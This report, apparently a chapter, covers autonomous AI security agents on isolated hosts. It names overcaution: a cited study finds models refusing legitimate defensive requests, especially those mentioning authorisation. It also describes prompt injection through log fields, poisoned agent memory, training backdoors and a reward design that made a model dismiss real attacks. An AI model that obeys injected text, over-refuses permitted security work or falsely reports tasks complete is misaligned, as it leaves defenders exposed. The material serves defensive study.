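Pandey and Bhujang tested three defences: marking the log fields as untrusted, filtering suspicious words, and restricting the model's answers to a few set forms. Restricting the answers worked best on average, but it worked worse than marking the fields when the attacker forged an administrator's authority. The model had already read the false claim by the time it chose among the permitted answers. Canale allowed an alert to be dismissed only when the model was highly confident and the alert's risk score was not too high. Choi and colleagues told the model to verify any claim that a file made about itself.

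Newer or stronger models seem harder to mislead, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled none of the 35 altered files harmless, but they gave 71 and 43 per cent of them, respectively, a verdict milder than "malicious". The models might have given some of those milder verdicts even without the alterations, because the researchers had selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts.

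Models also dismiss real attacks when the attacker has done nothing to influence them. When Canale gave flash-lite and Gemini 4 every alert from an earlier detection stage, the models removed about 90 per cent of the false positives. But they also removed every alert for between 31 and 44 per cent of the attacks that the earlier stage had found. An attacker may therefore benefit more from the model's ordinary mistakes than from injected text.

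Another defence uses a separate model to screen text before the main model reads it. In the system that Koutidis and colleagues built, screening raised the share of hostile inputs recognised from 25 to 94.5 per cent and blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines, but the median delay rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds. A smaller, faster screening model recognised 58 per cent. Most of the hostile inputs came from general collections of harmful requests, so the result is weaker evidence of how well screening catches carefully written cover stories. An attacker might also hide evidence by making it look like an injection, because the main model never sees a blocked record. The agent should therefore treat a blocked record as an alarm.

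Ordinary software can protect the model from some false claims by checking them first. If malware carries a security company's name, the software can verify the file's digital signature and pass the result to the model. Most false claims are harder to check. An isolated host may have no way to confirm that an administrator approved a repair, even if a log entry records the approval.

Dividing the work among several agents can make injection much more effective. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites tests with GPT-4o in which injected text caused a single agent to run code in 2 to 4 per cent of cases, while a group of cooperating agents did so in 72 to 80 per cent. Agents in the group passed on tasks with only part of the context, so an agent could receive an instruction without the information showing where it came from.

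### Teaching the agent the wrong lesson

An agent that learns can acquire harmful habits even without an attacker. Canale trained a small language model to judge alerts, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning. The model gained 1 point for dismissing a false alarm and lost 1 point for dismissing an attack. It gained 0.5 points for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a false alarm.

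If an alert has probability p of being an attack, dismissing it earns an average reward of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, while sending it to a person earns 0.5p. Dismissal therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4, which is a reckless threshold when a missed attack can be disastrous. Before reinforcement learning, the model dismissed 36 per cent of attacks of types it had not trained on. Afterwards, it dismissed between 43 and 86 per cent of them across the six training runs. Canale regards the reward as a likely explanation but could not prove it. A second round of training on labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, reduced this rate of dismissal to 13 per cent.

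An attacker can cause similar errors deliberately by poisoning the agent's experience. For example, the attacker might repeatedly make a harmless backup program look suspicious. Each time the agent stops the program, a backup fails, and the agent records the intervention as a mistake. After enough failures, the agent leaves the program alone, and the attacker then runs malware through it. The records are all genuine, but the agent wrongly assumes that future activity will resemble the past activity the attacker arranged.

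Language-model agents that keep notes between incidents face an added risk, because a false note can influence decisions long after the log entry that caused it has gone. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) includes poisoned memory among the main dangers of long-running agents. An attacker who can tamper with the model's training can make the agent carry out harmful actions when it encounters a particular trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Tests that do not contain the trigger may not reveal the tampering.

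Agents may also learn from neighbouring agents, which spreads bad lessons as fast as good ones. If one agent reports that a program is safe, others may stop checking it. Blue-17's signature check, from the AICA appendix, would reject a message from an unknown sender. It would not stop a false lesson sent by an uncompromised neighbour, or a message signed with a key the attacker had stolen from a neighbour. Requiring several agents to report the same lesson helps only if they learned it independently.

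*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences address prompt injection, while poisoning receives less attention. The simplest precaution against poisoning is to stop the agent from learning while it is deployed, but then it cannot adapt to a new attack until someone updates it.

### Provoking the agent into harming its own host

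Sometimes the attacker wants the agent to act. If a rule blocks any address that sends hostile traffic, the attacker can forge hostile traffic that appears to come from the server that supplies security updates. The agent then blocks the server and stops receiving updates. Koutidis and colleagues call this a self-inflicted denial of service. They warn that a wrong response on industrial equipment could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller and create a physical danger.

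An agent that places great weight on avoiding missed attacks is especially easy to provoke into stopping harmless programs. Suppose missing an attack does 20 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a harmless program. If the probability of an attack is p, stopping the program is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 5 per cent. An attacker who wants the agent to stop a vital program therefore only has to make it look slightly suspicious. Raising the threshold makes provocation harder but lets more real malware go unstopped. A separate, much higher threshold for vital programs helps, although it reveals which programs an attacker could use as cover.

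If the agent uses a language model, an attacker may also be able to steer it with text. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) gave 18 models a tool for running commands and text designed to make them install malware on their own machine, and the attack worked on 17. The text was in the request itself rather than hidden in a log, so the test was easier for the attacker than most real attacks on a host agent would be. The result still shows why a model's access to tools needs limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. *PocketAgents* (2026) likewise treats direct access to enforcement tools as unsafe and uses other software to check the model's proposed actions.

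### When the model refuses to help

AI companies train their models to refuse requests that could help criminals. Defenders have to discuss the same tools and methods as attackers, so this training can also block legitimate work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

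The models refused 12.2 per cent of requests overall, but 43.8 per cent of those for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker uses them), 34.3 per cent of those for malware analysis and none of those for log analysis. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words common in attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of other requests.

The models were more likely to refuse requests that mentioned authorisation. They refused 21.8 per cent of these requests and 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Attackers often claim to have permission, and the models may have learned to treat such claims as suspicious.

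An unattended agent that meets a refusal may be unable to rephrase the question, try another model or do the work by hand, as a person could. Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave the computer exposed while reporting that the task is complete. Its standing instructions probably also describe it as an authorised security agent, and such statements made refusals more common in the researchers' data.

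All three models date from 2024, and the refusal count includes vague answers, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The rates also varied widely, from 6.6 per cent for Llama to 19.5 per cent for Claude. A designer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a suitable model and testing it on the agent's exact tasks. The agent also needs a fallback, such as a fixed rule, for when the model gives no usable answer. Without one, alarming language in malware might protect it by causing a refusal.

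### Predictability and adaptability

Fixed rules always produce the same response to the same input, which makes them easy to verify, but an attacker can learn the pattern and work around it. Trained policies and language models can respond to situations that nobody described in advance, but testers can examine only a tiny fraction of their possible inputs. Some models also give inconsistent answers. Canale found that Gemini 4 could change its verdict on identical evidence, whereas flash-lite repeated all 169 of its alert verdicts in a second run.

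Small changes in training can matter as much as the choice of model. Canale also tested a model with 4 billion parameters, which is more realistic for an isolated host because it can run on a local graphics processor. After one round of training on labelled examples, the model dismissed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict, but it dismissed none after a second round. A designer could easily install the weaker version without noticing, because both versions dismissed the same share of false alarms in a separate test.

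Adaptability also helps less if the attack never reaches the model. Canale's complete system used Gemini 4 to judge alerts from an earlier detection stage, and it detected only 17 per cent of attacks whose types were absent from its tuning. The model could not detect attacks that had raised no alert. Giving it more freedom to investigate may help, but would also expose it to more text written by attackers.

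Combining the two approaches gave the best results. In Canale's complete system, a fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts straight to human analysts, and Gemini 4 judges only the rest. In three simulated periods, 80 per cent of the detected attacks reached the analysts whatever the model decided, and the model missed none of the other 25. In three further periods, it missed 4 of 23. An attacker who adapted cover stories to the model's verdicts failed to hide any of the seven attacks tested.

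An isolated host has no analysts to receive the riskiest alerts, so the fixed policy would need an automatic response for them. If that response is to stop the program, an attacker cannot prevent it with a cover story, but can get a vital program stopped by making it look dangerous. If the response is to wait, that tactic fails, but real malware keeps running.

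## Limits on what the agent may do and what they cost

Some defensive actions, such as isolating a server, do far more harm than others when the alarm is false, so designers restrict what the agent may do without approval. These restrictions can help an attacker, because a restricted action may be the only one that would stop a real attack.

### Ordering actions by reach and reversibility

The harm from a wrong action depends on how many programs, machines and people it affects, and on how quickly and fully someone can undo it.

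| Action | What it disrupts if the alarm is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe or raise an alert | Almost nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Throttle (slow down) a program or connection | One task, which finishes late | Remove the limit |
| Stop a program | One service | Restart it, though unsaved work is lost |
| Quarantine a file | Every program that needs the file | Move the file back |
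| Isolate the host | Everyone who uses the host over the network | Reconnect it |
| Revoke credentials | A user or service on every machine they log in to | Issue new credentials |
| Delete software | Everything that depends on it | Reinstall it, if a clean copy exists |

The order is approximate. Isolating a spare laptop matters less than stopping the only program that controls a pump. Revoking credentials deletes nothing, but it may disable an account used on hundreds of machines. The AICA rule that confines destructive actions to the agent's own computer therefore doesn't clearly cover revocation.

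Isolation comes in two forms. The host can stop communicating, or other machines can block communication with it. Microsoft's Defender security software offers both, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. If a laptop is offline when the isolation order goes out, the system retries for three days, after which an administrator has to issue the order again. A block enforced by the other machines works whatever state the laptop is in. A host agent acting alone can only stop its own host from communicating, and malware with administrator rights may be able to undo that.

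### A manifest of permitted actions

Designers can list an agent's permitted actions in a file and have ordinary software enforce the list. In *PocketAgents*, each agent consists of three data files. The manifest specifies the type of alarm that starts the agent, the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain and how many times it may query the telemetry. The prompt contains instructions for a language model on how to investigate. The context file describes the surroundings, such as trusted addresses and each host's job.

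When an alarm arrives, a program called the dispatcher selects the matching agent and gives its model read-only access to the telemetry. The model investigates and writes a report in a fixed format. The dispatcher checks that the report contains every required field and that the manifest lists the requested action. If both checks succeed and the report confirms an attack, other software carries out the action.

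A third check would require the target to appear in the records the model retrieved, which would prevent it from blocking an address it had made up. The researchers made this comparison only after each run, so the prototype would not have caught such an error in time.

Two agents were tested in a small simulated company network. One looked for command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware and its operator, and the other looked for data theft. The attack imitated the DarkSide ransomware group by scanning the network, spreading between hosts and copying files out. The agents could only request blocks on a network address and port. Each agent ran three times with each of three models.

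| Model | Attack blocked | Report rejected for its format | No attack confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the 13 trials that ended in a block, the attack infected one host and stole no files. In the other five, it infected seven hosts and stole four files. The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, and all of them applied to the attacker's real endpoint.

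One run with GPT-5.2 shows why the port mattered. A monitoring tool flagged a web server as suspicious, and the agent found two connections from it to the same outside address. One used port 9200 and carried ordinary monitoring data. The other used port 8888 and came from a process called splunkd, which contacted the address at regular intervals, as malware often does when checking for commands. The agent reported the address with port 8888, and the dispatcher allowed a single network block. The attack did not spread beyond the first host. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring as well.

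The strict format also allowed an attack to succeed. In its one failed trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight properly formatted reports during the investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the dispatcher did nothing. Accepting the most recent earlier report might have prevented this, but the dispatcher could also have acted on a conclusion that the model had since abandoned.

Every trial contained an attack, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic. A manifest can also permit an unwise action. For example, an attacker could still trick the agent into blocking its update server, and even the third check would allow this if the server's address appears in the telemetry. The design also assumes that the dispatcher can be trusted, which is risky if the dispatcher runs on a host where the attacker has administrator rights.

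### An envelope of permitted conditions

The PocketAgents manifest makes no exceptions for important machines or busy periods. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes limits that depend on the situation. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where the term means the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads and weather.

Their version is an envelope with four dimensions: assets (A), times (T), data sensitivity (D) and responses (P). Formally, it is a subset of A × T × D × P, the set of all possible combinations. The agent may act alone only if the whole combination is in the envelope. They give an example for a company's security centre:

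| Dimension | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers that run no live services, test accounts | Administrative roles in live systems, customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public and internal | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one host | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policies across several customers |

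An agent could normally isolate a test computer on its own, but it would need two people's approval to isolate a customer-facing server. Its permissions can expand temporarily. For example, a severe ransomware alarm might justify isolating a live server if the server has also just supplied a remote attestation, a cryptographic report of the software it has loaded.

The agent is also always in one of four control states, which determine how much it may do:

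- In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person approves them.
- In the reversible state, it acts alone but must be able to undo each action within a set time.
- In the high-impact state, it may take serious actions that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards.
- In the halt state, it stops working and keeps only minimal authority.

Alarms, staff orders and failed updates can each trigger a change of state. Kang and colleagues also measure whether a qualified person could have intervened in time.

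One example applies the scheme to an agent that sees a critical server renaming files in bulk. Ransomware does this when it encrypts files, so the agent isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes the account that the server's software uses to log in. But staff are moving the files as part of an approved migration, and the agent has interrupted a service that customers use.

The reviewers start with the control state, which is "reversible", and then check whether the action was inside the envelope. It was not, because the envelope excludes migrations, but nobody had given the agent the migration schedule. The logs are complete, a person could have intervened in time and the rollback works, so the reviewers place most of the responsibility on the organisation that deployed the agent. They place some on the supplier, because its detector reacted badly to unusual but harmless activity.

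Kang and colleagues recommend three changes to the agent. It should return to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing. It should need two independent signs of ransomware before containing a host. It should also lose its authority to act alone if it keeps making the same mistake on the same kind of machine.

The researchers applied their rules to an imagined incident and did not run an agent, so the rollback works because they assumed it would. The scenario also shows how easily people can misclassify an action. The agent freezes a software account on a critical system in the reversible state, but elsewhere the paper gives this as an example of a high-impact action.

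The first recommendation would cause problems on a host that has lost its connection. The host's information about planned changes would soon go out of date, putting the agent in the advisory state when nobody can receive its advice. An attacker could cause this by blocking the schedule, or could wait for a migration that the agent knows about. A host therefore needs a separate envelope for periods without contact, which might allow throttling and stopping unknown programs but forbid deletion.

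### When acting is worth the risk

An envelope determines which actions are allowed, but the agent still has to judge whether the evidence justifies taking one. Kott describes this as balancing the harm an action might do to a friendly computer against the losses that might follow from doing nothing. The earlier threshold of about 5 per cent for stopping a program is based on the assumption that the action averts all the harm. A more general formula also covers actions that only partly work.

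Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the loss from an attack that nobody opposes. Let e be the share of that loss that the action averts. If the agent does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it acts, a real attack still costs (1 − e)L and a false alarm costs C, so the expected loss is:

p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)C

Acting is better when this is less than pL, which simplifies to peL > (1 − p)C. Solving for p gives the threshold:

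p > C / (C + eL)

Suppose that needlessly isolating a server costs $20,000 in lost work, an unopposed attack costs $500,000, and isolation averts 60 per cent of that loss, or $300,000. The agent should then isolate the server whenever the probability of a real attack exceeds 20,000 / (20,000 + 300,000), or 6.25 per cent. The threshold is low because a missed attack costs much more than an interruption, so the agent should sometimes isolate the server even when the alarm is probably false.

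Throttling might cost $2,000 and avert 10 per cent of the $500,000 loss, or $50,000. It is worth doing if the probability of a real attack is above 2,000 / (2,000 + 50,000), or about 3.8 per cent. The agent can therefore throttle on weaker evidence, but if the attack is real, $450,000 of the loss would remain.

Passing an action's threshold shows only that it is better than doing nothing. To choose between actions, the agent has to compare their expected losses:

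| Probability that the alarm is real | Do nothing | Throttle | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,000 | $10,960 | $23,600 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $24,400 | $29,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $91,600 | $56,000 |

With these figures, throttling is best only when the probability is between about 3.8 and 6.7 per cent, and isolation is best above that. At 20 per cent, a rule that always tried throttling first would cost an average of $35,600 more per alarm than immediate isolation, unless the agent soon moved on to isolation.

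The formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs. Owners can estimate C from earlier outages, but L and e are harder to estimate because they depend on an attack that hasn't happened. The probability has to account for how rare attacks are. In the earlier example, where under 1 per cent of alarms were real, a single alarm would justify neither action.

Commercial products seem to require much stronger evidence before they act. Microsoft reports a confidence level of 99 per cent or higher for Defender's automatic containment actions, based on how often its detectors are right in real use. This figure is an average over many detections, while 6.25 per cent is the minimum for a single action, so the two are not directly comparable. But a vendor has good reasons to demand stronger evidence. Its customers often have analysts who can follow up weaker alarms, and who may still respond to an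 attack that the software leaves alone. A faulty detector can also affect thousands of customers at once, which makes a mistake much more expensive than $20,000.

### When the attacker can fake the evidence

The threshold works only if p reflects how often similar evidence has come from real attacks. An attacker who can produce that evidence at will can change this proportion. Suppose 10 of every 100 alarms of a certain kind are real. Because 10 per cent is above the threshold, the agent isolates the host each time. Over 100 alarms, this prevents $3 million in losses and costs $1.8 million in needless isolation.

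The attacker then stages 100 more alarms of the same kind. The agent still acts as if 10 per cent are real, although the true share is now 5 per cent. It isolates the host 100 more times, which raises the total cost to $3.8 million, and the policy does more harm than good. If the agent detects the deception and stops responding to these alarms, it avoids the cost but lets the ten real attacks through.

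The attacker can also time the attack for when isolation would cost the most. If isolating a host during a hospital's busiest hour costs $1 million, the threshold for that hour is about 77 per cent, but an agent that uses the average cost of $20,000 will still isolate the host at 6.25 per cent. The agent should therefore use a cost that varies with the host and the time of day.

In a test described by longform.social, a researcher staged an attacker's activity in a trial network, and Defender's automatic response disabled all 18 user accounts, including an administrator's.

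Designers can limit the damage by capping the number of disruptive actions in a given period, but an attacker can use up the cap with false alarms before starting the real attack. Requiring two kinds of evidence works better if one of them is hard to fake. Attackers who have to run a program on the host to fake evidence also take a risk, because isolating the host may cut off their own access. Forging traffic from outside is much less risky for them.

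### When security software causes the damage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its host software, which runs partly in the Windows kernel. Computers that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand because the machines kept crashing on restart before they could receive a fix.

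A bad update caused the outage, not an autonomous decision about how to respond to an attack. The outage is still relevant because an autonomous agent would also need high privileges and regular updates. It shows how much harm one error can do when it reaches millions of hosts at once.

Automated responses have caused smaller disruptions since then. In February 2026, an outside supplier's reputation list wrongly classified a harmless file as dangerous. SentinelOne corrected the list and set its software on every host to allow the file, according to its *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026). An earlier notice, preserved in IsDown's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026), reports that some customers' machines were quarantined from the network because their policies allowed automatic enforcement. Other customers received only alerts, so the limits on automatic action prevented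 harm in this case.

A more damaging mistake followed a real security incident at DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates. Computers use certificates to check the identity of websites and software publishers, and they trust a certificate if it traces back to a root certificate stored on the machine. After criminals obtained some code-signing certificates, Microsoft quickly added a detection rule to Defender. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that the rule was too broad and caused Defender to remove legitimate root certificates from some Windows systems. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* identifies two affected certificates and warns that the error could have disrupted secure connections and checks on signed software. Some organisations believed the alerts and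 rebuilt whole systems, which added to the damage.

A host agent that can revoke credentials could mistakenly lock users out of their accounts, as Microsoft's cloud identity service, Entra, did at various organisations in April 2025 (TechRadar, *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*). According to Microsoft's explanation, reproduced in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), the company had accidentally recorded some of the tokens that keep users signed in, so it cancelled them as a precaution. The cancellation mistakenly generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Entra then treated the site's author as a risky user and blocked the account until the password was reset.

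One defensive action had created false evidence for another. A host agent could make the same mistake, for example by stopping a program and then treating the resulting errors as further signs of attack. It should therefore label the effects of its own actions and exclude them from its estimate of p.

In three of these cases, the error came from a central service and reached many machines at once. An agent that makes its own decisions on an isolated host can't spread a mistake to other machines, but it also can't receive a correction from outside.

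### Rollback

Rollback means undoing a defensive action by restoring the earlier state. Before the agent acts, it has to save whatever the action will change. To quarantine a file, for instance, it records the file's location and permissions, moves the file to protected storage and notes which programs were using it. If the alarm proves false, it puts the file back, restores the permissions, restarts the programs in the right order and checks that they work.

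Kang and colleagues would require people to rehearse the rollback before the agent may take a reversible action alone. The rehearsal is timed from the start of the rollback to a safe, restored state. If it fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority until it passes a new test. High-impact actions need at least a documented fallback that keeps the risk low.

A fast rollback lets the agent act on weaker evidence because it reduces C, the cost of acting on a false alarm. If isolating a server loses $5,000 of work an hour, a four-hour interruption costs $20,000. Ending it after 15 minutes reduces the cost to $1,250 and the threshold for acting from 6.25 to about 0.4 per cent. This works only if someone can establish within 15 minutes that the alarm was false. If no staff are available, the agent has to find new evidence itself, because reconnecting the host on a timer would also release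 real malware.

Rolling back an action doesn't undo all its effects. Restarting a program doesn't restore data it held only in memory, and customers who left during an outage may not return. Rollback can also help an attacker, who may cause the agent to misclassify quarantined malware as harmless and restore it. The agent should therefore require independent evidence before releasing a file.

An agent's action also has to leave the means of undoing it intact. Defender could still be updated after it mistakenly removed DigiCert root certificates, and Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, says that the update should automatically restore them. An agent that needed one of those certificates to verify its own updates might have rejected the correction.

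In another incident, the wrong action did remove the means of repair. Kaseya (2026) reports that antivirus products, mainly Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, wrongly flagged an update to its Datto remote-management software as malicious and quarantined one of the program's files. Administrators use this software to monitor and repair computers remotely. The affected devices appeared offline, and Kaseya says people had to restore the software manually. A designer can reduce this risk by forbidding the agent to touch the tools that rollback depends on, although attackers could then use those tools to hide their activity.

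Where staff are available, they can release a contained device or re-enable a disabled account from a central console after an investigation, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that Defender also offers more limited containment for critical machines. This leaves less to undo if the alarm is false.

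### Why defenders have less freedom than attackers

Shahriar and colleagues compared 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from research on language-model agents. All the offensive systems could execute some actions autonomously, compared with 85.7 per cent of the defensive ones. The defensive figure includes assistants that mainly support a human operator, so this comparison understates the difference in autonomy. While 83 per cent of the offensive systems could complete a whole task with little or no human involvement, only 14.3 per cent of the defensive ones could.

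The survey attributes the gap between offensive and defensive agents to different goals as well as technical ability. Designers build offensive agents to complete an attack from start to finish, often in a sandbox where mistakes harm nobody. Designers of defensive agents care more about safety, accountability and being able to explain a decision, because quarantining a host or cutting its connection can disrupt an organisation's work. They deliberately restrict the agent's autonomy for this reason.

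The action threshold leads to the same result. A criminal whose agent crashes a victim's server loses little beyond that one opportunity, so the criminal's C is close to zero and almost any promising action is worth trying. Both kinds of mistake hurt the defender, since a wrong action interrupts the organisation's own work and a missed attack damages the organisation.

This difference matters more as attacks speed up. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert sent on 1 December 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to work faster and against more targets. It urges organisations to name people who may carry out pre-approved, tested containment actions, which saves the time needed to find someone with authority during an attack. On an isolated host, the agent itself must hold that authority,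 so the owners have to decide before contact is lost which actions it may take and which it must not take, even if the attack then succeeds.

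## How malware blinds or disables the agent

An agent protects the host only while it is running and receiving accurate records. If the program from the invoice gains administrator rights before the agent stops it, the program can shut the agent down or interfere with the records the agent depends on. Whether the agent keeps working depends mainly on which of the two has more privilege.

### Why equal privilege is not enough

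When one program tries to stop another, the operating system checks the first program's privileges but cannot tell whether the purpose is malicious. Administrators need to stop, update and remove security software, so the operating system gives them ways to do this, and malware with administrator rights can use the same ones. Malware running inside the kernel faces even fewer barriers.

An agent and malware with equal privileges can therefore disable each other. Jeff Tang, a consultant on Windows security, told Channel Dive that this is true of any security product that runs at the same level as the malware. The agent is there first, so it may block the malware on arrival. After that, the malware is more likely to win, because it has a single target and its author may have practised on a copy of the agent. The agent has to pick out one hostile program among hundreds of harmless ones without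 damaging the rest.

If the malware has kernel access and the agent does not, the agent has almost no defence, because its records and actions pass through the kernel, where the malware can alter them. The agent therefore protects itself mostly by keeping malware from gaining privilege.

Some attacks on an agent are easier to notice from outside than others:

| What the malware does | What happens to the agent | What the security centre receives |
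|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent | It no longer detects or blocks anything | Nothing |
| Freezes the agent | It stays in the list of running programs but does no work | Nothing |
| Cuts off its telemetry | It runs but has no evidence to judge | Reports without alarms |
| Falsifies its telemetry | It draws wrong conclusions | Reassuring reports or false alarms |
| Blocks its reports | It can still detect and act on the host | Nothing |

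If an agent stops reporting, the monitoring centre can investigate, although someone may only have closed a laptop. Missing events are harder to notice when the agent is still reporting. Security software usually asks the kernel to notify it when a program starts or opens a file, and malware in the kernel can cancel those notifications. The agent could test for this by creating a harmless file and checking that the notification arrives. Malware that recognises the test can let that notification through and suppress the others.

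False records can do more harm than missing ones because the agent may act on them and stop a program that the host needs. Blocked reports matter less to an autonomous agent than to an ordinary EDR product because the agent's designers expected it to work without contact. But the agent still loses second opinions, updates and the chance to call for help.

### Three requirements for a trustworthy monitor

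In 1972 James Anderson set out three requirements for a reference monitor in a study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. It must meet these conditions:

- It is tamper-proof, so no program it controls can change it or switch it off.
- It is always invoked, so no program can reach a resource without passing the check.
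- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

A host agent does more than Anderson's monitor, but its owners rely on it in much the same way. Current agents fall short of all three requirements.

They are tamper-resistant at best. An ordinary program usually cannot stop a commercial agent, but malware in the kernel can.

Whether an agent can check every program before it runs depends on where in the system the agent itself runs. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on the design of Windows, told Channel Dive that a product with code in the kernel can examine a new program and stop it before it does anything. Products outside the kernel have traditionally learned of the program only after it started, which may be too late if it does its damage quickly. Even an agent in the kernel misses whatever runs before it loads, and it usually does not load at all when Windows starts in Safe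 Mode, a reduced mode for repairs. *EDR killers explained*, a study by the Slovak security company ESET, notes that attackers do use Safe Mode for this purpose, but rarely, because restarting a machine is conspicuous and may go wrong.

The size requirement is the furthest from being met. Kott accepts that the AICA design is necessarily complex, and that making such a system highly reliable is difficult and expensive. Commercial products have been growing for much longer, and Channel Dive reports that some vendors have had to review decades of code to work out what their software needs from the kernel. Frequent updates make the problem worse, since a complete test of one version would reveal little about the next. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024 showed that an update can quickly make a working product defective.

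Designers can get closer to Anderson's third requirement by splitting the agent into a small component that enforces a few simple rules and a larger, more complicated one that judges what is happening. An error in the larger component can still lead to a bad decision, but people have a realistic chance of checking the small one, which holds the most privilege.

### How often attackers disable security software

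Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, now often disable security software first. Encryption is hard to hide because it changes many files quickly, and the gangs keep producing new versions of their ransomware. ESET found that they prefer to switch off the defences just before encrypting, rather than disguise every version.

In March 2026 ESET was tracking almost 90 tools that attackers used to blind or disable security agents. Seven were simple scripts, 15 were legitimate utilities or other freely available software, and 54 exploited flawed drivers. A driver is software that usually connects the operating system to hardware, and many drivers run in the kernel. Windows normally requires a driver to have its publisher's digital signature before loading it. The signature shows where the driver came from, but a genuine driver can still contain a flaw that lets an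 attacker act in the kernel. A smaller but growing group of tools freezes the agent or blocks its reports without using a driver.

The Gentlemen, a gang that emerged in late 2025, supplies such tools to its affiliates, the criminals who rent its ransomware and carry out the break-ins. Affiliates therefore need little skill to attack an agent. ESET's *Killing me gently*, published in June 2026, describes at least eight variants of the gang's main tool, each using a different flawed or malicious driver. The tool has a list of more than 400 processes to shut down. ESET used AI to match these processes to 48 security products and warns that the matching may contain small errors. The gang has also adopted three tools from elsewhere and has turned newly published methods into working tools within days.

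ESET drew on incidents it had observed and on the gang's internal data, which leaked in May 2026. ESET had suspected since February that the gang's leaders maintain the tools themselves, and the leak confirmed it. But the study counts variants and targets, and a product's presence on the list of targets doesn't prove that the tool can stop the product's current version. ESET may also have missed some tools, which would make its count too low.

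Poireault (2026), in *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques*, reports that disabling EDR has become standard practice among the leading ransomware groups, according to Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware. Halcyon counted 1,988 publicly claimed attacks by 89 groups in the second quarter of 2026, 5.7 per cent fewer than in the previous quarter, but the figures do not show how many involved disabling EDR. The count may also be unreliable, because criminals have reason to exaggerate their claims and a victim who pays quickly may never appear in them.

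*Ransomware and Cyber Extortion in Q2 2026*, Di Liberto's report for the security company ReliaQuest, lists 90 groups and ranks The Gentlemen first for the quarter. But Halcyon ranks the gang second, with 214 claims against Qilin's 293. The ReliaQuest report also describes a gang that returned after 11 months of silence, named 75 victims in June and shut down EDR from the kernel.

All three companies gain if customers worry about these attacks. ESET's study also promotes the company by mentioning that it protected customers against the gang's tools months before the leak. Halcyon's commercial interest is more obvious in *The Ransomware Gap in the AI Era* (2026), its survey of 100 security executives. The survey found that 98 per cent used EDR but only 25 per cent trusted it to defend them, a result that favours Halcyon because it sells an additional layer of defence. The survey measured confidence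 in EDR, not how often it failed.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which has no product to sell, also warns in its *Advisory on New Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) Killer Tool* that several ransomware groups are using such a tool. The advisory suggests that they are not simply sharing one leaked copy. There is therefore good evidence that such tools are widespread, but little evidence of how often they succeed.

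The figures also come from ransomware attacks, in which the attacker needs the agent disabled only briefly. A spy who wants to stay for months has more reason to leave the agent running and falsify its telemetry, because a disabled agent may attract attention. Counts of disabled agents would not include such cases.

### What an administrator can always do

In August 2026, researchers showed how an attacker could use one of Microsoft Defender's drivers against security software, according to SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026). Microsoft replied, the article reports, that this needed no immediate fix because the attacker must already be an administrator.

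The reply is reasonable for deciding which flaws to fix first. Someone with full administrator rights can already install drivers and remove programs, so the method makes it easier to gain power they could get in other ways. But the reply also means that Windows does not guarantee an agent's survival once an attacker has those rights. Capable attackers can by definition gain them, so the agent lacks this guarantee when it most needs it.

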